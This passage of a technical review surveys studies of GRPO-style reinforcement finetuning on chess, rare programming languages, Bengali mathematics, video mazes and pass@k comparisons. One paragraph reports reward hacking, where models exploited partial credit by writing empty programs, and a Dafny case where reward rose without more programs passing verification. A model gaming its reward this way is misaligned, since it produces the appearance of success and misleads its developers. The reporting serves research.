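| Written reasoning, after GRPO | 52 | 10 | 0 |
| Latent reasoning, before GRPO | 48 | 10 | 19 |
| Latent reasoning, after GRPO | 61 | 9 | 0 |

Legal moves were common before GRPO, so many groups of attempts must have contained both legal and illegal moves, and the model learned to make legal moves more often. The last model made 23 more legal moves than the first but the same number of best moves, so the additional legal moves were hardly ever the best ones.

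With only 100 positions, the test could easily miss a gain of a few percentage points. It also counted only the best move, so it could not detect a shift from terrible moves to mediocre ones, which this reward would encourage. Still, the result agrees with Hwang and colleagues' and shows how a model can learn the easier part of a reward without learning the harder part. Kshirsagar had first tried a reward that added points for legality and quality. The model learned to earn the legality points, but its moves became worse than before GRPO.

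### Success with rare programming languages

The clearest success is in programming languages. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on five languages that make up little of the publicly available code. They trained a separate copy for each language on 5,369 competitive programming problems, with 32 attempts per problem. A program earned a reward of 1 if it produced the right output on every test and 0 otherwise. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results on a separate programming benchmark. The shares of public code come from The Stack v2, the largest public collection, in which Python's share is 3.56%.

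| Language | Share of public code | Solved before GRPO | Solved after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 0.53% | 11% | 23% |
| R | 0.35% | 10% | 15% |
| Julia | 0.10% | 10% | 22% |
| Fortran | 0.07% | 0% | 15% |
| OCaml | about 0.5% or less | 1% | 7% |

Fortran is the most interesting case because the model almost never wrote a correct program before finetuning. The researchers drew as many samples from the base model as they had during training, and 0.09% of the programs were correct, or 158 in about 172,000. At that rate, at most 158 of the 5,369 groups could have contained a success. Yet 6.64% of the programs written over the whole training run were correct. Reinforcement finetuning can therefore improve a model that initially succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, even with a sparse reward.

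The number of successful groups may help explain this. In the puzzle game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, about 80 successful groups gave a run a 90% chance of taking off. If the 158 correct programs were spread over many different problems, the Fortran run would have had more than 80 successful groups, though that figure, from such a simple game, may not apply to programming.

The model also had relevant skills from other languages, since competitive programming problems need much the same algorithms in Fortran as in Python, which it knew far better. For OCaml, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 classify the bugs in programs written before and after training. The share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, perhaps because they are easier to spot in a program that is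 otherwise sound. Much of the improvement thus came from writing the language correctly. A habit such as declaring variables properly helps with almost every problem, so a success on one can improve the others, whereas learning the best move in one chess position helps much less with the next.

For Fortran and OCaml, the researchers also added advice on the language to the training prompts. To get this advice, they showed o3 several faulty programs written by a base model and asked for 10 to 20 sentences. The advice may have produced many of the first successes. The trained models did not need it afterwards, since the benchmark prompts left it out.

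After supervised finetuning (SFT) on 1,987 Fortran solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the same model solved only 2–3% of the benchmark, compared with 15% after GRPO. Razin and colleagues found the opposite on NarrativeQA, where SFT did far better. However, Claude Sonnet 4 itself solved only 12% of the benchmark, so many of its example solutions were probably wrong.

Two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, did not improve when trained on the same problems. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues suggest that the problems were too hard for these models. That explanation would fit the idea that a model needs some initial successes, but it remains a guess without the models' starting success rates on these problems.

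In one study, researchers tried giving partial credit to programs that ran without errors or passed only the example tests, but the models were very likely to exploit this, for instance by writing empty programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification. Partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification gave the model a usable training signal, but the average reward could rise without more programs passing verification.

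### Bengali mathematics, with and without supervised training

The same training run can succeed with one part of a reward and fail with another. In *GanitLLM*, Roy Dipta, Mahbub and Najjar (2026) trained three Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems written in Bengali and to reason in Bengali. The reinforcement finetuning used GRPO, with the easier problems mostly first, and a reward of up to 4 points: 1 for the format, up to 2 for a correct answer, and 1 if at least 80% of the reasoning was in Bengali. The table gives accuracy on the Bengali version of MGSM, a set of school-level problems, and the percentage of characters in the reasoning that were Bengali.

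| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bengali in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 69.2% | 14.8% |
| | Reinforcement finetuning only | 82.4% | 14.9% |
| | SFT only | 74.0% | 86.7% |
| | SFT, then reinforcement finetuning | 76.8% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| | Reinforcement finetuning only | 59.6% | 18.7% |
| | SFT only | 48.8% | 87.8% |
| | SFT, then reinforcement finetuning | 52.8% | 87.8% |
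| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 8.4% | 12.4% |
| | Reinforcement finetuning only | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| | SFT only | 28.4% | 88.6% |
| | SFT, then reinforcement finetuning | 28.4% | 88.7% |

All three models solved some of the problems before training, and reinforcement finetuning alone at least doubled the accuracy of the two smaller ones. It did not teach any of them to reason in Bengali, although doing so would have earned an extra point. The untrained models usually reasoned in English even when the prompt told them to use Bengali. If hardly any of their attempts reached the 80% threshold, they would almost never have received the extra point, and training would have had almost nothing to reinforce. This resembles the second situation that Razin and colleagues described, in which the reward conflicts with a model's strong existing tendency.

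The reward for correct answers may also have discouraged the use of Bengali, because the models probably reason more accurately in English. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B were indeed more accurate after reinforcement finetuning alone than after the full procedure. Counting how many sampled answers reached the 80% threshold would help separate the two explanations.

SFT changed the language quickly, and the subsequent reinforcement finetuning preserved it. Roy Dipta and colleagues compared their ordering of the problems with a random order, in both cases after SFT. On this test, the randomly ordered runs ended with about the same accuracy or slightly better, but they took 3.8 to 5.6 times as many steps to reach their best checkpoint. The researchers argue that random order causes many groups with no correct answer and prevents effective learning, but here such groups seem to have slowed learning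 without stopping it. The researchers had also removed every problem that a 32-billion-parameter model failed to solve in 32 attempts, which would have made such groups less common.

### Video mazes that began near zero

In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of GRPO to Wan2.2, a video-generation model with 5 billion parameters. The model receives a picture of a maze and has to produce a video in which an object, such as a coloured ball, moves along the best path to the goal. Before any training on mazes, it never produced an exactly correct path, though it reached the goal by some route in 6.9% of attempts on the regular mazes.

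The researchers' standard reward gave partial credit. Half of it depended on how much of the path was correct before the first mistake, 30% on an exact match, and 20% on keeping the maze walls unchanged. The table shows the results on regular mazes.

| Training | Exact path | Reached the goal | Path correct before first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Reinforcement finetuning only | 0.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
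| SFT only | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| SFT, then reinforcement finetuning | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

Without supervised finetuning (SFT) first, the reinforcement finetuning achieved nothing, even though a video could earn credit for a partly correct path. Before any finetuning, the model got so little of the path right that this part of the reward can't have varied much from video to video. The model could more easily earn reward for keeping the walls unchanged, but that taught it nothing about the path.

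After SFT, a sparse reward for exact matches alone raised the score from 33.3% to 58.3%, nearly as much as the combined reward did. Liu and colleagues describe this improvement as limited, but it is a gain of 25 percentage points. Partial credit made little difference once the model succeeded in a third of its attempts, and the main obstacle before SFT was the lack of a suitable starting point. As with chess, the researchers didn't measure how often similar material appeared in the pretraining data.

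### A run with no reward for 156 steps

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a first serious attempt at reinforcement finetuning in which every model output failed an automatic check and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Verma concluded that the task was far too hard for the base model. The reward began to rise after Verma switched to an easier task, with difficulty increasing gradually. Verma names neither the model nor the original task, so the case illustrates a missing learning signal but provides no evidence that unfamiliar text was the cause.

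A reward of zero can also have a more mundane cause. When Verma trained a model on the number game Countdown, the first version failed because a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer before it was finished. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3. It is therefore worth reading some of the outputs before blaming pretraining for a flat reward on an unusual task.

A model can still be learning despite long stretches without reward. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics because 70% of its steps had no reward, but the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

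### How the studies judge pretraining coverage

The table compares the starting points and results of these studies, along with their evidence that pretraining covered the subject thinly.

| Study | Success before reinforcement finetuning | Result | Evidence of thin coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, chess | About 2–6% if the model picked a legal move at random | Plateau at 25–30% with dense reward | Models failed tests of basic chess |
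| Kshirsagar, chess | 38–48% legal moves, 9–10% best moves | More legal moves, no more best moves | Refers to the results of Hwang and colleagues |
| Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, Fortran | 0.09% on the training problems | From 0% to 15% on new problems | Share of a public code collection |
| Roy Dipta and colleagues, Bengali | 8–69% accuracy | Higher accuracy, but reasoning still in English | Bengali's share of another model's pretraining text |
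| Liu and colleagues, video mazes | 0% exact paths | No exact paths without SFT | None beyond the poor starting performance |
| Verma, unnamed task | None in 156 steps | No learning | None |

Only the studies of programming languages and Bengali cite figures for how rare their subject is, and both report substantial gains in accuracy. However, the figures describe text other than the pretraining data of the models studied. Roy Dipta and colleagues cite figures for Google's PaLM, an older model whose pretraining tokens were 0.026% Bengali and 0.4% Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen models may have had quite different proportions.

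The chess and maze studies have a more basic weakness. If researchers infer thin coverage from a model's poor performance, they can't then use it as an independent explanation of that performance. Even with ample coverage, the models may have performed poorly because they were too small or the task was hard.

A programming language's rarity also did not reliably predict the model's initial success rate. Julia and Fortran have nearly the same share of The Stack v2, but Qwen3-4B solved 10% of the benchmark problems in Julia and none in Fortran. Lua is five times as common as Julia, yet the model did about equally well in both. Julia's syntax is closer to Python's, which may have mattered more than the amount of Julia code in the corpus. An estimate of mismatch would therefore need to include related text as well as text in the language itself.

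Esoteric programming languages, most of them invented as puzzles or jokes, would make a stricter test. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) includes Brainfuck, which has only eight instructions, each a single character. The benchmark provides full documentation in the prompt, so a model does not have to know the language beforehand. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) sets the same problems in four of the benchmark's languages. The problems are simple enough for an introductory programming course, so the difficulty comes from expressing the solution in an unfamiliar language.

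Both works test finished models, and nobody appears to have published a study of reinforcement finetuning on these languages. Researchers could test much more directly how much an unfamiliar language limits reinforcement finetuning by training copies of one base model on the same problems in Python and in Brainfuck, especially if they first measured how often the base model succeeded in each.

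## Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement finetuning

Only 0.09% of Qwen3-4B's Fortran programs were correct before reinforcement finetuning, so one can describe its later success either as a new ability or as a rare one that became common. Many studies that compare released models with their finetuned versions disagree on the same question. Most of them use mathematics and programming, where it is easy to check thousands of attempts. These studies bear on what Razin and colleagues expect because, if finetuning only makes existing solutions more frequent, it can't help with a task the model never solves.

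### What pass@k measures

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, researchers draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that a random choice of k of these attempts includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@1, averaged over many problems, is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, pass@k also counts problems that the model solves only occasionally, and many researchers treat it as the limit of what the model can solve.

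Training can raise one of these figures and lower the other. For example, it might make the model much better at the easier half of a test's problems but worse at the harder half.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, easier half | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, harder half | 3% | 0.1% |
| pass@1 | 16.5% | 45% |
| pass@8 | 58% | 50% |
| pass@128 | 99% | 56% |
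| pass@10,000 | 100% | 100% |

After training, the model is almost three times as accurate as the original on a single attempt, but the original does better when both get six or more attempts. The trained model catches up by 10,000 attempts, because training made solutions to the harder problems rarer but did not eliminate them.

A rise in pass@k is just as ambiguous. If training raises a problem's success probability from 0.0001 to 0.05, pass@128 rises from about 1% to almost 100%, which looks like a new ability. But a softmax model gives every output some probability, so in a literal sense finetuning can only make existing outputs more or less frequent. The disagreement is about how rare a solution must initially be for learning to produce it to count as a new ability.

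*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models become able to solve new problems by improving existing skills, because errors compound over a long solution. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time completes the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. A test with 128 attempts would then very probably count the problem as newly solved, although the model could already do every step before it improved.

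### Original models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement finetuning. They made similar comparisons for programming and for problems with pictures, starting from instruction-tuned models. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without solved examples.

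The finetuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its finetuned version at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and its finetuned version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a list of programming problems, the finetuned model solved one that the original had missed, but it solved 20 in total and the original solved 23.

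Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
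| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps of finetuning more than doubled accuracy on new problems and reduced pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added only 3 points of accuracy and reduced pass@256 by more than 4 points. Three of the six algorithms the researchers compared finished with a higher pass@256 on new problems than the original model, by at most 0.6 points. The results are therefore good evidence that finetuning seldom widened the range of solvable problems in these runs, but weaker evidence for the researchers' broader conclusion that the base model limits what finetuning can achieve.

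With this many attempts, some correct answers are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Such luck helps the original model more, because its answers are usually more varied. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the finetuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Luck probably doesn't explain the result, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

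### Questions gained and lost

The main counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 project in which researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on varied tasks for an unusually long time. They argued that earlier studies had stopped training too early and had tested models on subjects in which they were already specialised. They reported that prolonged training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, especially on tasks where it had started out poorly. They also periodically reset the reference model used in the KL penalty, a step that also helps in the theory of Huang and colleagues.

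In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's developers, re-examined ProRL and several other models question by question. They define a question as accessible to a model if the model's success probability on it exceeds a threshold ε. They can't observe that probability, so they count a question as accessible if at least one of n attempts passes the checker, which makes the effective threshold roughly 1/n. For most of the mathematics comparisons, n was 4,096 or 8,192.

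Wu and colleagues then sort each question into one of four categories. The category is preservation if both models solve the question, expansion if only the finetuned model does, shrinkage if only the original does, and "out of support" if neither does.

| Finetuned model | Preservation | Expansion | Shrinkage | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
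| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are noise, because a question with a success probability of 0.0001 would count as solved in only 56% of tests with 8,192 attempts. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common. ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses are much too uneven to be chance, while Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be.

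ProRL solved 48 questions that the original model had failed, 39 of them outside mathematics. Those 39 were 5.5% of the original model's 705 failures outside mathematics, while ProRL solved 6.6% of the 136 failures in mathematics. These rates give no sign that ProRL was better at finding new solutions in less familiar subjects, where its developers think finetuning adds more.

Results varied by puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the original model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the original model solved 40%. On three other tasks, including another graph-colouring one, ProRL still solved more problems at the largest number of attempts tested. These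 three are the study's best evidence that finetuning can make problems solvable in a practical number of attempts.

ProRL's starting model also limits what the comparison can show about pretraining. It was distilled, meaning it had already been through SFT on solutions written by a stronger model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes prolonged training of a model from the same family, notes that the starting model often formatted its answers badly. Some of its low initial scores on easy puzzles therefore reflected poor formatting, which it learned to correct.

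Supervised finetuning (SFT) can increase the number of questions a model solves when allowed many attempts, even where reinforcement finetuning of the same model reduces it. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics dataset using either SFT or DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. On the Minerva benchmark, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, DAPO 55.2% and the original model 63.2%. Across six benchmarks, DAPO reduced the total number of solved questions on four, while SFT reduced it on none. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a distilled model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if the teacher's solutions supply approaches that the student rarely samples.

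### Interference between problems

Vanishing gradients alone don't explain why a model would get worse at hard problems. If a problem provides no learning signal, its success probability should stay about where it was. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute the decline to training on other problems. For a small step with learning rate η, training on an output y for problem x changes the log-probability of a solution y′ to another problem x′ by approximately

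$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y|x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y'|x')$$

where A is the advantage of y. The dot product plays the same role here as the overlap between the story example and an easier story, and the harm comes from negative overlaps. Problems that the model often solves produce most of the reinforced outputs, so they have the most influence. Nguyen and colleagues call the result "winner-take-all".

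Researchers finetuned two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they sampled four responses to each problem from each model. The probability of the correct responses fell as training continued. Pass@256 on four benchmarks dropped below its starting value after about 300 steps, and larger falls in the probability of these correct responses were associated with larger falls in pass@128.

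The probability measure doesn't distinguish interference between problems from competition among solutions to the same problem. If a model learns to write one correct derivation almost every time, its other correct derivations become less likely even though it still solves the problem. The correlation with pass@128 makes harmful interference plausible, but the measured probability and pass@128 could also both fall because the model's outputs become less varied.

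Finetuning may fail on some tasks by changing how a model solves problems, as happened with Qwen2.5-Math. On the training problems, the model was more accurate when it reasoned in ordinary language than in Python code, and finetuning made ordinary language dominant. This change hurt performance on Minerva, where code had been more accurate before finetuning. Shao and colleagues saw the opposite shift, towards code, when they trained a Qwen2.5-Math model with random rewards. The dominant style therefore depends on the training setup as well as the model.

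In Nguyen and colleagues' main results, GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark but lowered success at the largest number of attempts in 10 of them. Llama had the biggest drop, from 48% to 25% on the 2025 AIME with about a thousand attempts. The researchers then trained only on problems where the model's greedy answer was wrong and added a penalty for forgetting the original model's outputs. After these changes, success with many attempts exceeded the original model's in 9 of the 12 cases. The decline is therefore avoidable, but the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more.

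### How a falling total can hide new solutions

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the decline can coexist with real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts per problem, and tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 test attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

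The researchers explain this by how much an update can still improve pass@256. If a model has a 1/8 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%, and further training can only make it more consistent. The share of problems in a batch with seven or eight correct attempts rose from 16% at the start of training to 64% by the end. Between the 5th and 20th training pass, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

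In another run, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Standard GRPO ignores these problems, but their method gave each failed attempt a negative weight, as a fixed baseline does. On difficult benchmarks, the trained model's pass@256 rose above the original model's.

The model may still have learned only from problems it could sometimes solve. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% has a success probability of about 1.8% per attempt, so all eight attempts at it fail 87% of the time. Many of the problems used in the run were probably like this. The method would probably help much less with a problem like the story example.

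They also calculated how easily chance could produce an apparent gain. Suppose a model solves a problem in none of 256 attempts before training and one of 256 afterward. If its success probability hasn't changed, the single success was equally likely to fall in either test, so it is weak evidence of learning. If there were five successes, all five would fall in the second test by chance about 3% of the time. A count of newly solved problems is therefore much stronger evidence of learning when the model solves each of them several times.

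Part of the gain in ordinary accuracy also comes from how the model presents its answers. When the researchers accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, scores rose, especially for the original model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that finetuning changes which outputs models produce rather than how they internally represent arithmetic errors. That fits the view that finetuning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, at least in arithmetic, which pretraining covers very well.

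### Why mathematics and code say little about mismatch

The original models could already solve most test questions with enough attempts, so finetuning had few left to add. This fits the synthetic experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which pass@128 rose only on problems somewhat beyond the pretraining range. If finetuning fails to expand the set of mathematics problems a model can solve, that is therefore poor evidence that it would also fail to do so in an unfamiliar subject. Success in mathematics also does not show that finetuning would work where the model almost never succeeds at first.

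Contamination further complicates the comparisons. If the pretraining corpus contained some of the test problems, the original model may occasionally reproduce their solutions, which raises its pass@k and makes finetuning seem to add less. If the finetuning data contained the problems, the finetuned model has the advantage. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that after finetuning, a model's responses to prompts from its training data resemble one another more than its responses to new prompts do. Checking for this similarity can help detect test problems in the finetuning data, but not in the pretraining corpus.

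AI systems solved several long-standing open problems in 2026, and their pretraining text can't have contained the proofs. But such systems combine pretraining, reinforcement finetuning and a search over many attempts. The proofs don't show how much each component contributed unless the full systems are compared with versions that lack one of them.

### Finished models on improbable answers

Another approach is to test a finished model on versions of a task that range from common to rare. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this with a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. In one task, o1 had to decode messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Its accuracy was 92% when the decoded message was very probable text and 47% when it was very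 improbable, although the decoding procedure was the same.

The rarity of the task mattered less. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% compared with 100%), but it needed many more tokens for the second letters. On a harder sorting task, where every word began with the letter i, it did better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. Older models had shown much larger gaps between common and rare versions of a task.

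These results show that text probability can still influence a model after reinforcement finetuning. McCoy and colleagues couldn't test o1's own base model, so they couldn't measure how much finetuning reduced this influence. The accuracy figures are from 2024 and don't indicate how well current models would do.

### Chess positions increasingly far from known play

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested more recent models on three sets of 500 chess positions. The familiar positions each appear at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. The researchers created the intermediate positions by playing 20 random half-moves from the start of a game and discarding any position in the database. They created the unfamiliar positions by placing pieces on random squares, subject to a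 few rules.

The models received each position in FEN notation and had to suggest the best move. The table gives the average loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, compared with the best move. Illegal moves count as a loss of 1,000, the maximum. The GPT-5 figures are approximate, and Gemini and Claude used their lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
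| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 434 | 830 |

All the models did far worse in unfamiliar positions. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 8.2% in intermediate ones and 51.6% in unfamiliar ones. For Claude, the rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Some of Claude's failures were notation errors, since 14.4% of its answers did not contain a properly written move. But the overall pattern held when the researchers used a different notation.

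The illegal moves are better evidence than the centipawn losses, because the rules are the same in every position, while random positions may be harder to play well. But random positions differ in more than familiarity. For example, randomly placed pieces can easily leave a king in check, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. Pleiss and colleagues also had no access to the pretraining data, so they inferred familiarity from the game database.

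More reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in intermediate ones and 65% in unfamiliar ones. The percentage reduction was smallest in unfamiliar positions even though the model used about five times as many tokens on them as on familiar ones. However, the largest absolute improvement came in unfamiliar positions, and the largest relative improvement came in intermediate ones, which were absent from the database. Both results are hard to reconcile with Pleiss and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge.

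The comparison varies how long a finished model reasons, not whether it received reinforcement finetuning, so it can't show whether finetuning failed to teach the models to handle unusual positions or whether their developers never trained them on such positions. The tests date from September 2025 to March 2026, and later models may do considerably better. To isolate the effect of finetuning, researchers would have to finetune one base model on equal numbers of familiar and random positions and measure its success on both kinds before and after.

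## Training methods for tasks with almost no initial success

If reinforcement finetuning fails because a model almost never produces a rewarded output, it should start to work once such outputs become more common. Several groups have tested this by adding easier problems, partial credit, parts of solutions or worked examples to training on tasks that a model had failed in every measured attempt. A likelihood-based objective such as MaxRL can't make rewarded outputs more common on these tasks by itself.

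### Easier problems in a graph search

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths through star-shaped graphs, which have several branches extending from a central node. The prompt lists the connections between nodes and names the node at the end of one branch. The model must write the path from the centre to that node, and it receives a reward of 1 only if the whole path is right. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches of ten nodes each.

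The task requires almost no outside knowledge. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without mistakes would be right one time in ten, and GRPO can learn from that success rate. The base model therefore probably failed because it made mistakes while following a branch.

Ordinary training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, never earned any reward on the hard graphs. Three more elaborate methods also failed:

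- VinePPO gives each reasoning step its own credit, based on how much the step changes the model's chance of success.
- Progress rewards do the same, but estimate the chance of success with a second model.
- Best-of-N-aware finetuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage varied answers.

All four methods learned an easier version of the task with three branches of three nodes, which the base model solved about 20% of the time. Faulty code is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. Best-of-N-aware finetuning also made the model's outputs degenerate into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute this to large updates that lowered the probability of failed attempts when there were no correct attempts to reinforce. A stronger KL penalty kept the outputs stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

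The researchers then went back to Dr. GRPO and made half of the training graphs easier. When the easier graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones too. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to check only two branches before answering. Graphs with five branches of two nodes did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. Training on a mixture of the hard graphs and all three easier kinds worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easier problems are useful.

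In one side experiment, a model trained only on easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, solved about 65% of the hard graphs. This fits the earlier estimate of how much easier inputs can help with a difficult one.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) add in a blog post about these experiments that SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions also helped. Both remedies made correct paths more common and both worked, as the explanation predicts. But the experiments cover one small model and one artificial task, in which harder problems are larger versions of easier ones.

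### When partial credit helps

VinePPO and progress rewards are meant to provide a dense reward, but they failed on the graphs. Both methods estimate the value of a partial solution by completing it several times and counting how many completions succeed. If every completion fails, the estimated value is zero before and after each step, so the step gets no credit. These rewards are therefore dense only if the model completing the solutions sometimes succeeds.

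Prakash and Buvanesh therefore repeated the experiment with progress rewards, using second models that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the steps received nonzero credit, but the model being trained still solved none of the hard graphs, and its outputs often degenerated into repetition. The researchers suspect that the second models were too different from the one being trained. A stronger model may be able to finish partial solutions that the weaker one can't, and credit for those doesn't help the weaker model get closer to an answer. Varied rewards are therefore not enough if earning more reward doesn't lead to full success.

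Partial credit worked much better in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built DELTA, a collection of programming problems. Some are puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text notation for these factories and explained it in every prompt. Solutions to the original game existed only as images, so no pretraining corpus can have contained programs in this notation. That makes DELTA one of the closest tests of the claim about unfamiliar text.

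In the main experiment, a program had to accept every robot whose tape contained a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it on 742 similar problems with three kinds of reward.

| Reward during training | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress, then a plateau with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
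| Share of tests passed at first, then 1 only for passing every test | Nearly 100% of programs fully correct |

Here partial credit came from running the program, so the model could earn some even if it had never written a fully correct program. Clay and colleagues had a similar advantage on their competition problem, where a judge model could recognise correct intermediate steps.

The partial credit was useful mainly for getting started. After the switch to the stricter reward, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly. Each step used 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 correct programs during the plateau. About 35 successful groups also gave even odds in the puzzle game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. The tasks are too different for this match to mean much, but a success rate that looks like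 zero on a graph can still be enough for learning.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking" and interpret it as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. Grokking usually means that a model first memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones, but in these runs success jumped on the training problems themselves. The theory also predicts a plateau followed by a steep rise when a small success probability slows its own growth, so the jump need not reflect a sudden discovery.

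The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same puzzles, and with Qwen on another family of factory puzzles and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. In the run on the other puzzle family, performance collapsed when training continued too long.

Two methods shortened the plateau. One was to save correct programs and add up to three of them to the model's new attempts at the same problem. This made the jump come earlier, but the rise afterwards was slower. Also showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue made the jump come earlier too, but training became less stable.

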